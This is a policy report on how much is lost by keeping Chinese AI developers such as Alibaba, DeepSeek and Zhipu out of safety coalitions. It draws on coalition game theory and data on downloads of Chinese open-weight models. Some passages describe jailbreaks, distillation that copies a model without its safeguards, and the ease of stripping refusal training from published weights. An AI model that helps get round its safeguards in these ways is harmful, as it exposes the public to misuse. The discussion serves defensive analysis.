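# Costs of excluding Chinese developers from AI safety coordination

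## Who coordinates on AI safety, and how Chinese developers are kept out

AI safety coordination is work that AI developers and governments do together to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. They compare methods for testing models, warn each other about attacks, agree on practices and, more rarely, accept common limits on what they build or release. A safety coalition is any group that does this, whether its members are firms, governments or both. The best-known coalitions date from 2023 and 2024. American firms dominate the industry-run coalitions, which have no Chinese developers as members. A Chinese developer is any firm headquartered in China that trains general-purpose AI models, such as Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM).

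*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) defines coordination as several parties acknowledging shared views or agreeing to pursue common goals, each independently and in parallel. Collaboration means pursuing shared goals jointly, and cooperation covers both. The paper's example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 nations and the EU reaffirmed a shared intent about the design and use of AI without any joint effort to act on it. Joint model testing by the US and UK safety institutes is collaboration. The distinction matters for China because a firm can adopt the same safety practices as its rivals without working with them, whereas joint testing requires access to people and systems, and governments worry about giving that access.

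### Open weights, distillation and safety frameworks

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it, see what people do with it or fix flaws in copies already downloaded. Chinese firms release many of the most widely used open-weight models, which is the main reason their absence from safety coalitions could matter to people outside China.

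Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It has many legitimate uses, but it becomes adversarial when done at industrial scale to another company's model, against that company's terms of service. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, the main industry coalition, testified on the subject to a US House subcommittee. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, warned that the student acquires the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards, and that malicious users can freely exploit those capabilities once the student is openly released. The Forum's members began to act jointly against adversarial distillation in 2026, which makes Chinese developers a likely target of the coalition as well as outsiders to it.

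A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. For example, a developer might commit to testing whether a model gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, and to holding the model back until stronger safeguards are ready if it does. Each developer writes its own framework, so developers can differ widely in what they count as dangerous.

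### The industry coalition

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. Meserole named the same six members, all American, in June 2026. The Forum is a small non-profit that is funded by members' fees and does not lobby. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $3 million for the 2025 fiscal year.

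The Frontier Model Forum's members jointly write guidance on biological risk, cyber risk, the security of AI systems and safety frameworks. They also support the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme they started with philanthropic donors. One of the fund's grants paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research.

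The most exclusive benefit of Frontier Model Forum membership is a March 2025 agreement to share information privately. The Forum says the agreement covers vulnerabilities (such as a new way to bypass a model's safeguards), threats (who is trying to break into or manipulate a model, and how) and capabilities of concern (such as skill at cyberattacks or weapons development). Developers outside the Forum receive none of this information through this channel.

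Much of the rest is public, which limits what Chinese developers miss. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a way to rate jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The framework rates each jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily an attacker can deploy the technique and how easily others can discover it. The Forum has published the first version and invited outside experts and organisations to comment until December 21, 2026. An engineer at Alibaba can read the framework, apply it and send comments, but Alibaba is not part of the group that drafted it.

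A more demanding industry body may soon operate alongside the Forum. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of that reporting by 李, gives the body's name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and lists its planned tasks as supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, and accrediting auditors. The planners had not decided who could join. They did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers, although a developer could still be included if its model reached the relevant capability threshold. Because so many Chinese developers publish their weights, that choice would exclude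 most of them at the start, even if that was not the intention.

### The government bodies

Several governments created AI safety institutes after 2023, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. In 2024 these institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ten current members, and China is not one of them: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

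The network focuses on measurement. It presented its first joint guidance in Seoul in July 2026, covering how outside evaluators should choose tests, keep results comparable, draw out a model's full ability and keep usable records. The guidance is technical and public, so a Chinese laboratory could follow all of it.

The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI does not issue licences and cannot block a release.

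President Trump and the heads of six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. NDTV Profit (2026), in *'Robust Internal Control'*, reported that the signatories promised internal controls and outside auditors, and that no court can enforce the promise.

"Western-only" is therefore a loose label for these bodies, and "without China" is more accurate. The industry bodies are Western, or more exactly American, but the government network includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya. Membership is also mixed in a separate declaration on secure AI supply chains, which the United States and nine partners signed in November 2026. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists India, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates among the partners, along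 with Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Asked about that agreement, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groupings.

### Law, admission criteria and missing invitations

A Chinese developer can be outside a coalition because the law prevents it from joining, because it doesn't meet the entry requirements, or because nobody invited it. People who argue about exclusion often treat these reasons as one, but they call for different remedies. A coalition cannot waive a law, but a developer can work to meet the requirements, and existing members can invite it at any time.

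US export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers who work with partners in a rival country may have to check those partners against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List of controlled items, which includes encryption software. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that may not receive items covered by US export rules without a licence. The department added Zhipu in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading research centre, in March 2025, both on national security grounds.

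These rules still allow a firm on the Entity List to hold conversations, read published guidance or sign a public pledge. But export law blocks some private exchanges, because an unpublished account of how somebody broke a model's safeguards could contain controlled technology. It also discourages many others, because even the Forum's existing members find the boundary unclear. Meserole told Congress that sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allow. If American firms hesitate over what they may tell each other, they will hesitate far more over what they may tell a Chinese member.

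Export restrictions can also widen suddenly. In June 2026 the US government used export regulations to bar foreign nationals from accessing an Anthropic model. Asia Society identifies the model as Fable 5, while RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, names Mythos and adds that Trump later lifted part of the ban. The order applied to foreigners in general, so export law can also obstruct a coalition's joint testing of American models with British or Japanese partners.

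Admission criteria are a softer barrier. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a firm to be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The firm must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and prove that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must support safety research, including third-party evaluations, and take part in and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years. The criteria do not mention nationality.

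A Chinese developer could probably meet the Frontier Model Forum's capability requirement for membership. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, so a candidate need not match the current best. In June 2025, Singer, Elmgren and Guest judged in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that DeepSeek's success had already confirmed the global competitiveness of China's most advanced models. The safety requirement looks harder to meet, since it calls for published rules and proof that a review can stop a launch. Zhipu's signature of the Seoul commitments in 2024 would count in its favour, but a pledge to publish a safety framework is weaker evidence than a framework in use.

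The Forum's membership page lists members and criteria but not applicants, so an outsider cannot tell whether a Chinese firm has applied unsuccessfully or never applied. The absence of Chinese firms does not by itself prove that the Forum bars them, since xAI, an American developer, is not a member either.

The remaining barrier is the lack of an invitation. No licensing rule stops governments from discussing with Chinese officials how to log an evaluation, yet the members of the measurement network have not brought China in. China had no institute to send when the network formed in 2024, but since February 2025 it has had a body that describes itself as a counterpart to the members' institutes. The White House Accord is an even clearer case, because it is an agreement between an American president and the companies he brought together.

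Some industry bodies accept Chinese members. In October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which develops open standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), announced that China's Ant Group had joined as a Gold Member. The foundation had 305 members by then. Ant Group's membership shows that American and Chinese firms can still belong to the same technical body. It doesn't prove that a Chinese firm could join the Forum's private exchange, because the foundation works on how agents connect and operate together, which touches on security but doesn't require anyone to reveal dangerous capabilities.

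Beijing also sets limits. RTVI, citing Reuters, reports that Chinese officials met with the country's leading laboratories to discuss restricting foreign access to their models, including open ones. A Chinese firm therefore might not be free to accept an invitation from abroad to coordinate on safety.

### Where Chinese participants are present

China takes part in the wider discussion of AI safety. It signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI Safety Summit, in Britain in November 2023, endorsing the view that many AI risks are international and need international cooperation. Singer and colleagues find that including senior Chinese figures at Bletchley and in similar forums helped to make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one that ranks below economic growth. This is modest evidence that inviting China influenced policy thinking there.

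Chinese experts have also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. China was one of about 30 countries that nominated a member of its advisory panel. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, senior Chinese and Western scientists meet in a private capacity and issue consensus statements. Ordinary research collaboration is more extensive than either. Bucknall and colleagues report that US and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, and that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017. However, most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

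China's partial counterpart to the safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders launched alongside the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. Singer and colleagues describe it as a network of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua University, whose main task is to represent China abroad. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They credibly claim government support, though the exact relationship is unclear. The association does not test models itself, but some of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The quality of their testing is sometimes hard to judge from outside.

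A network whose purpose is measurement gains most from members that do measurement, and in 2026 Asia Society found that Beijing still had no body clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of frontier models. This complicates the case for inviting China. Asia Society also found the American side fragmented, with expertise and authority in different agencies. The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. The two governments have since discussed an emergency channel for AI incidents, which was not yet operational in mid-November 2026, according to VOA.

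Beijing has meanwhile built its own coalition. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Venezuela among the founders. The Business Times' *Waico* reports that no G7 country or EU state signed.

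Western countries stayed out even though China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, had invited all countries to join a month earlier. He made the offer while the G7 was discussing which "trusted partners" should get access to leading American models, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026). WAICO's founding agreement sets no conditions about political systems or values and strongly emphasizes narrowing the technology gap between rich and poor countries, according to Tehran Times' *Iran becomes a founding member of WAICO*. Safety is among WAICO's stated aims, but it cannot do what the Forum does because its members are states, and most of the companies that train the most advanced models outside China are from the United States, which has not joined.

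The Chinese participants at Bletchley, in the scientific dialogues and in the association are mostly officials, former officials and academics. The engineers who decide how to test the next Qwen or DeepSeek model, and when to publish its weights, mostly have no foreign counterparts to talk to in these forums.

### How to measure the cost

It is tempting to add up every harm that Chinese models do and call the total the cost of exclusion. That would be a mistake. The cost is the difference between what happens without Chinese members and what would happen with them:

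cost of exclusion = expected harm without Chinese members − expected harm with them

The harm from excluding Chinese developers is the difference between the harm that occurs and the harm that would have occurred if they were members. Suppose that misuse of Chinese open-weight models causes 100 units of harm a year, and that membership would have cut this to 90 by leading their developers to test more carefully. Exclusion then adds 10 units. If the developers would have released the same models in the same way as members, exclusion adds none, however dangerous the models are. When a coalition publishes its guidance, outsiders lose only the chance to help shape it and access to the members' private discussions.

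Likewise, the risks of admitting Chinese developers should include only those that membership would add. A spy who can already steal a secret from outside does not become more dangerous by joining a working group, unless membership gives the spy new access. Estimating either the costs of exclusion or the risks of admission requires a comparison with a hypothetical case, because nobody has observed DeepSeek as a member of the Forum. Any estimate therefore has to rest on what Chinese developers already do without being asked and on what membership has changed for the firms that have it.

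## What a coalition loses when a major developer stays outside

If the members of a safety coalition allowed DeepSeek or Alibaba to join, each firm's decision would depend largely on what it would gain and lose. Economists have studied such choices since the early 1980s, first in cartels and later in pollution treaties. In both, a participant bears all the losses from its own restraint, while outsiders share the benefit. The same is often true of AI safety. A developer that delays a dangerous release loses sales, while the delay protects everyone, including competitors that did not wait.

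### Internal and external stability

d’Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983), in *On the stability of collusive price leadership*, asked why any firm would stay in a cartel. In their model the members hold back output to raise the price, and the firms outside sell as much as they like at that price. An outsider therefore always earns more than a member. But a member that leaves makes the cartel smaller and the price lower, and this loss can outweigh what the firm gains by selling more.

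A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. Let M(k) be what a member earns when the coalition has k members, and O(k) what an outsider earns:

internal stability: M(k) ≥ O(k − 1)

external stability: M(k + 1) ≤ O(k)

A coalition is stable when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. d'Aspremont and colleagues proved that an industry with a finite number of identical firms always has at least one stable cartel. Their proof adds firms one at a time as long as each gains by joining, so the process ends either when no other firm wants to join or when every firm is inside. With infinitely many tiny firms, no cartel is stable, because no single departure affects the price. The leading AI developers are few and large, so they are closer to the finite case, where a stable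 cartel exists.

Environmental economists applied these conditions to treaties. *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (Carraro, 1993) used them to study countries that suffer from each other's pollution, and found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the countries negotiating. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) started from the fact that no outside authority can enforce such a treaty. Its models imply that these agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource. *Modesty pays* (Finus, 2004) summed up the work that followed, which found that under a wide range of assumptions few countries sign and the outcome is only slightly better than with no treaty.

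### Five developers and a shared risk

A small example shows why coalitions stay small and when a coalition loses something by excluding a firm. Five identical firms each choose a level of precaution, q, at a cost of q²/2. Each firm gains 1 for every unit of precaution that any of the five takes. A firm acting alone weighs its own gain of 1 against the rising cost and chooses q = 1. Each member of a coalition of k firms counts the gain to all k members, so it chooses q = k. Total precaution is then k² + 5 − k. A member's payoff is k²/2 + 5 − k, and an outsider's is k² + 4.5 − k.

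| Members | Total precaution | Payoff of each member | Payoff of each outsider | Payoff of a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | – | 4.5 | – |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 11 | 6.5 | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 9 | 16.5 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 25 | 12.5 | – | 16.5 |

The largest stable coalition has three firms. A member of a three-firm coalition gets 6.5 whether it stays or leaves, while a fourth firm would fall from 10.5 to 9 by joining. The gain from leaving a coalition of k firms is (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, which is zero at three members, 1.5 at four and 4 at five. This formula does not depend on the number of firms outside, so the limit would still be three in an industry of fifty. In a cartel example with the same cost function, d’Aspremont and colleagues found that three is the only stable size in any industry of four or more firms.

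Now suppose three American firms form the coalition and bar a Chinese firm. The Chinese firm would have stayed out anyway, so total precaution is 11 with or without the ban. All five firms together would have produced 25, but lifting the ban would not recover the missing 14 units, because firms would still be tempted to free-ride.

The answer changes if members receive a club benefit, an advantage only they get, such as the Frontier Model Forum's private warnings about threats. A benefit worth 1.5 to each member is just enough to keep a fourth firm in the coalition, which raises total precaution to 17. Barring that firm would now reduce the total by 6 units. A benefit of 4 keeps all five firms in, and barring one would cut the total from 25 to 17. Exclusion therefore reduces precaution more when membership is more valuable, at least if the excluded firm would value membership as much as the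 members do.

Payments can also enlarge a coalition. Carraro found that members can use their own gains to finance transfers to new signatories, and that such schemes can even bring in every country, but only with some form of commitment. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a version for AI laboratories. An intermediary arranges deals in which laboratories share computing power and data, charges a fee that pays for safety research, and shuts out any laboratory that goes around it. A laboratory that cheats saves one fee but loses all its future deals, which are nearly certain to arise in a small industry. The argument is theoretical and assumes the deals are worth far more than the fee. Pooling resources is also dangerous in Kapelko's model, because it speeds up the race unless the fee offsets the extra risk. Sharing warnings about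 incidents would be a safer benefit than sharing computing power.

The limit of three depends on what a departing firm expects the others to do. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the pessimistic view that only small coalitions are stable with an optimistic view, drawn from cooperative game theory, that everyone can stay together. The example can produce either result. A firm that leaves the five-member coalition gets 16.5 if the other four carry on. But a coalition of four is not stable, so another firm would leave, and the first would end up with 10.5. A firm that foresaw this would stay and keep its 12.5. The limit also depends on the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, showed that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but that "small" can mean fewer than three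 for some problems and 200 for others, so the limit of three in this example is not a forecast for AI.

### Displacement

In the five-firm example, outsiders choose 1 unit of precaution whatever the members do, because another unit is always worth the same. In practice, another unit may be worth less once others are careful, so outsiders may relax. Displacement is the part of a coalition's safety gain that outsiders undo, either by taking less care or by winning more of the market. In the example, three members together add 6 units. If outsiders undo a quarter of that, 4.5 units are left and the total is 9.5 instead of 11.

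The figure of a quarter is only an illustration. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses an extreme case in which two parties' efforts are perfect substitutes and each wants only a certain total, so every unit one party adds leads the other to cut a unit, until the other has none left to cut. In the five-firm example, the two outsiders supply only 2 units to begin with, so cutting their effort could undo at most a third of the members' gain. They could undo more by taking customers, since each customer who moves from a careful firm to a careless one loses the careful firm's protection.

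*Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1991), the earlier working paper version of Carraro's study, found that large coalitions can be stable if countries depend little on each other's emissions, or if the damage from imported pollution barely affects the damage from a country's own. Outsiders then have little reason to respond to what members do. But this does not guarantee a large coalition. In the five-firm example, outsiders do not respond at all, and the coalition still stops at three members.

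Excluding a developer causes a harm only if membership would have prevented it. A Chinese developer might undercut its more careful competitors even inside the coalition, so their displacement isn't necessarily a result of excluding it.

### Which risks depend on the least careful developer

The example adds everyone's precaution together, which suits only some risks. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three kinds of public good by how individual contributions combine. A total-effort good depends on the sum of the contributions, a weakest-link good on the smallest, and a best-shot good on the largest. Varian illustrates the difference with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on its builders' combined work or on the height of its lowest point, and if the city has several walls, perhaps only the highest matters.

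Neither economist was writing about AI, so matching AI risks to these types takes some judgement. Harms that grow with ordinary use, such as fraud or bad medical advice, are closest to the total-effort type, so a developer outside the coalition matters roughly in proportion to its share of users.

Deliberate misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem, because the attacker can choose which model to use. If four developers build strong safeguards and a fifth publishes an equally capable model without them, the work of the four does little to stop someone who wants help making a pathogen. Open weights make that gap permanent. A careless outsider whose models lag behind becomes a weak link only when those models are capable enough to help, and until then the leaders' precautions do protect people.

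Safety research that anyone can use is mostly a best-shot good. Once somebody publishes a reliable way to detect deception in a model, a second method of the same quality adds little. A coalition that excludes a Chinese laboratory from such work loses only the chance that the laboratory would have found something better or sooner as a member, and the laboratory might publish its findings anyway.

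*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this sorting. It draws on 43 sessions of a strategy game in which players act as the American and Chinese governments and as AI companies. The facilitators concluded that a few well-resourced actors can greatly increase the risk, for example by open-sourcing advanced technology, or greatly reduce it by contributing safety research for common use. They also saw players form national blocs, with Chinese firms siding with China and American firms with the United States. These findings are the facilitators' impressions, and the game's rules shaped what players did, so the findings are better evidence that such outcomes are plausible than of how likely they are.

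An outsider can do the most damage with weakest-link risks, but firms are also less tempted to free-ride on these, because nobody can rely on others to make up for their own neglect. Hirshleifer found that people fall less far short of the ideal contribution under the weakest-link rule than when contributions add up, and further short under the best-shot rule. Suppose each of the five firms gains 1 per unit of the lowest precaution among them. Each firm then wants to match the least careful one, up to a level of 1, which is also the best level for the group. A firm that stays below 1 must doubt that the others will be careful, find precaution unusually expensive, or care less about the harm.

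The right response depends on the cause. If the fifth firm's costs are twice the others', it stops at 0.5 and the other four have no reason to go further. Sharing tools that halve its costs would bring all five to 1 and raise each original member's payoff from 0.375 to 0.5. The members would therefore have a selfish reason to help a Chinese developer that lacks expertise in testing. Sharing the same tools with a developer indifferent to the harm would achieve much less.

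Outsiders can sometimes reach the better level without joining. Varian shows that if one party moves first in a weakest-link problem and the other can see what it did, both end up at the highest level that the less willing party will accept. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports that laboratory subjects who moved in turn behaved much as the theory predicts for all three kinds of good, while those who chose at the same time made only partial progress towards the ideal. Western developers that publish their safeguards and test results may therefore get some of the benefit of including Chinese firms without admitting them.

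Varian also finds that as the number of parties grows, a system that depends on total effort becomes more reliable and one that depends on the weakest link becomes less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include a party that finds precautions very burdensome. For weakest-link risks, this weakens the case for admitting just one or two developers, because most of the gain comes from including the last careless one. If Alibaba joined a coalition and raised its standards while another developer kept releasing equally capable models without safeguards, an attacker would use the other developer's models.

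### Unequal firms, competition and imperfect monitoring

The five firms have been identical so far. Now suppose one gains only half as much as the others from each unit of precaution, perhaps because its home government is less likely to punish it after an accident. Three ordinary firms can still form a coalition, and total precaution is then 10.5. The reluctant firm would need an extra benefit of 3.75 to join as the fourth member, compared with 1.5 for an ordinary firm. If it joined, total precaution would rise to 15 and each of the other three would gain 2.875, so they could each pay it 1.25 and come out ahead. But each of the three would gain more by leaving and letting the others pay, so Carraro's transfers work only if the members are committed to staying.

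*Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment* (Petrakis and Xepapadeas, 1993) looks for the conditions under which countries that care more about the environment can afford to pay less concerned countries to join an agreement. Such differences in concern usually make a coalition smaller, unless its members can pay the reluctant ones and commit to continuing the payments. If the Chinese firm is the reluctant one, the coalition loses less by excluding it than the identical-firm example implies, because the firm was less likely to join.

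Competition for customers also shrinks the coalition. In the example, the third member does equally well by staying or leaving, so if stricter testing costs each member even 0.1 in lost sales, one leaves and total precaution falls from 11 to 7. Competition can also turn members against admitting a rival that wants to join, and in that case the coalition does lose something by excluding it.

Imperfect monitoring does more damage than either. The analysis so far has assumed that a firm could leave the coalition but not cheat while remaining in it. The other members reduce their own precautions when they see a firm leave, but not when it cheats in secret. A member of the three-firm coalition that secretly cut its precautions from 3 to 1 would raise its payoff from 6.5 to 8.5. In the five-firm coalition, a secret cheat would gain 8, so a club benefit of 4 is enough to make every firm join but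 not enough to make them keep their promises. If the others detected cheating half the time and then withdrew the benefit, the benefit would have to be worth 16 to deter a firm that considers only the current round.

Monitoring of AI developers is still weak. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed safety treaties, notes that researchers generally regard model evaluation as an immature science. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot guarantee that a model is safe. The less a coalition can check what a Chinese member does, the less it loses by keeping Chinese developers out. But members might accept audits that an outsider would refuse, so membership could improve the monitoring.

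### What research joint ventures show about leaving out a competitor

A coalition that mainly shares information is more like a research joint venture, in which competing firms share research but sell separately, than a pollution treaty. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, modelled firms whose research lowers their production costs and partly leaks to competitors. If the firms share their results but each decides alone how much research to do, each holds back because its research also helps its competitors. Technology then improves less than it would without the venture, and prices are higher. If the firms also decide jointly how much research to do, the combined benefit to consumers and producers is highest in most cases.

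That comparison is about how members organise their research. In *Strategic Choice of Partners*, Röller, Siebert and Tombak (2000) extended the model to ask whom a firm would leave out. They considered a large firm with low costs and a small one with high costs. Without a venture, the large firm does more research and pulls further ahead. A venture would give both firms the same improvement and let the small one keep more of the market. If the gap between them is wide enough, the large firm refuses the venture, even if the small one offers to pay more of the research costs.

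Röller and colleagues examined 174 ventures that American firms registered between 1988 and 1994, and found that firms of similar size were more likely to be partners. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, since such firms may simply have more similar research needs.

In other models, insiders have a similar motive. Yi (1998), in *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, found that a venture covering the whole industry is both efficient and stable if any firm may join. When members can restrict entry, they usually do, partly to keep their competitors' costs high, and payments between firms do not remove that incentive. *Endogenous Technology Sharing in R&D Intensive Industries* (2010) finds that, among three unequally efficient firms, either all three share their technology or only the two most efficient do.

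In the pollution models the outsider prefers to stay out, but in these models it wants to join and the insiders exclude it. The Frontier Model Forum has features of both. An agreement to delay risky releases would burden its members and benefit outsiders, so Chinese firms might decline to join. Private information about new attacks is useful to whoever has it, so Chinese firms might well want access, and excluding them then causes a real loss.

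Leaving firms out is not always harmful, even in this theory. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Venture*, found that two competing ventures can lead to lower prices than one that includes every firm. Yi (1998), in *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, found that an exclusive membership rule can lead to more research than an open one when much of the research leaks to outsiders. A coalition of all the firms would still be best in Yi's model, but it rarely forms under either rule because firms free-ride.

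These results apply only partly to safety. In the models, members gain when a competitor has higher costs. But if DeepSeek released an AI model that helped somebody cause an epidemic, American developers would suffer with everyone else and might face harsher regulation. Members therefore have less reason to withhold safety information when the harm would spread. The commercial motive for exclusion applies better to failures that mainly hurt a firm's own customers, because those customers may move to a competitor.

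The models also include lower costs and prices as benefits but omit harm to third parties. Faster progress is always good in these models, but in AI it may increase the danger. The efficiency of an industry-wide venture is therefore a weak argument for admitting Chinese developers to a safety coalition.

Kamien and colleagues' warning about sharing research without making joint decisions is more useful. A Chinese firm that received the coalition's safety findings without promising to do any testing of its own might do less safety research than before. Existing members might also do less, because their findings would now help a Chinese competitor. Published findings already create much of this temptation, so Chinese membership would add to it only through the findings the coalition keeps private.

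## Influence over Chinese open-weight models

The main argument for bringing Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu into a safety coalition is that membership might lead them to train, test and release their open-weight models more carefully. This matters because attackers can choose the least protected model. Membership can influence only the decisions that a developer still controls.

### Where a developer's control ends

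A promise to a coalition could change what a developer does at any of several stages. When choosing training data, the developer can leave out material that would teach dangerous skills, such as detailed laboratory methods for working with viruses. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests. If the model will work as an agent, the developer can also train it to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the emails or documents it reads. Next, the developer can test the finished model for dangerous abilities. Finally, it decides whether to publish the weights now, later or never.

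Once the weights are public, the developer has little power over how people use the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that monitoring, user bans and classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) all require the developer to control access to the model. People who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily.

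After a developer releases an open-weight model, other people fine-tune it (train it further on their own data) or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models. Its report *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) attributes about 39% of the site's downloads in 2025 to independent developers, up from 17% before 2022. Many of them compress, adapt and redistribute other developers' models, so they determine much of what ordinary users can run. Companies also host open models on their servers and sell access. These companies can screen requests and ban abusive customers, but the original developer's promises to a coalition do not bind them.

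Data filtering should last longer than refusal training. A model trained to refuse still contains the harmful knowledge, so a user who removes the refusals can get it. If the model never learned the material, the user would have to collect the missing data and train the model on it, or distil it from another model. Filtering probably suits biology better than cybersecurity, because a model that finds and fixes software flaws for honest customers has learned much of what an attacker needs. Developers also have to filter data before training, so a firm that joined a coalition could apply filtering only to its future models.

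A decision to delay or withhold a release also has lasting effects. Outsiders cannot modify weights they do not have, and defenders can use the extra months to repair vulnerable software. Even after publication, the developer can still influence use indirectly by releasing a safer version that users may move to. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. But the old version remains available to anyone who prefers it.

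### How widely people use Chinese models

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. They also counted derivatives, which are new models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one, and measured traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which customers send requests to many models. OpenRouter measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) instead counted only downloads within a year of a model's release.

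| Measure | What it counts | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads, November 2023 to February 2026 | Requests for the files of about 1,500 language models | 56% (1.15 billion, against 723 million American and 163 million European) | Lambert and Brand |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | Adaptations of the tracked models with more than five downloads | 70% | Lambert and Brand |
| OpenRouter traffic, January 2026 | Tokens handled by the month's ten most used open models | 73% | Lambert and Brand |
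| Downloads in the year to spring 2026 | Models of all kinds on Hugging Face | 41% | Hugging Face |
| Downloads in 2025 | Recent models, up to one year after release | Over 45% | Praas and colleagues |

Hugging Face's share is lower partly because its count includes more models. About half of all downloads on the site over the past four years went to models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear home country. Lambert and Brand, who count only models from American, Chinese and European organisations, leave most of those out.

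Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, about four-fifths of all downloads of Chinese models in Lambert and Brand's data. Firms better known for very large models, such as Moonshot and Zhipu, had far fewer. In a late 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had only 10% as many downloads a month after release as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point.

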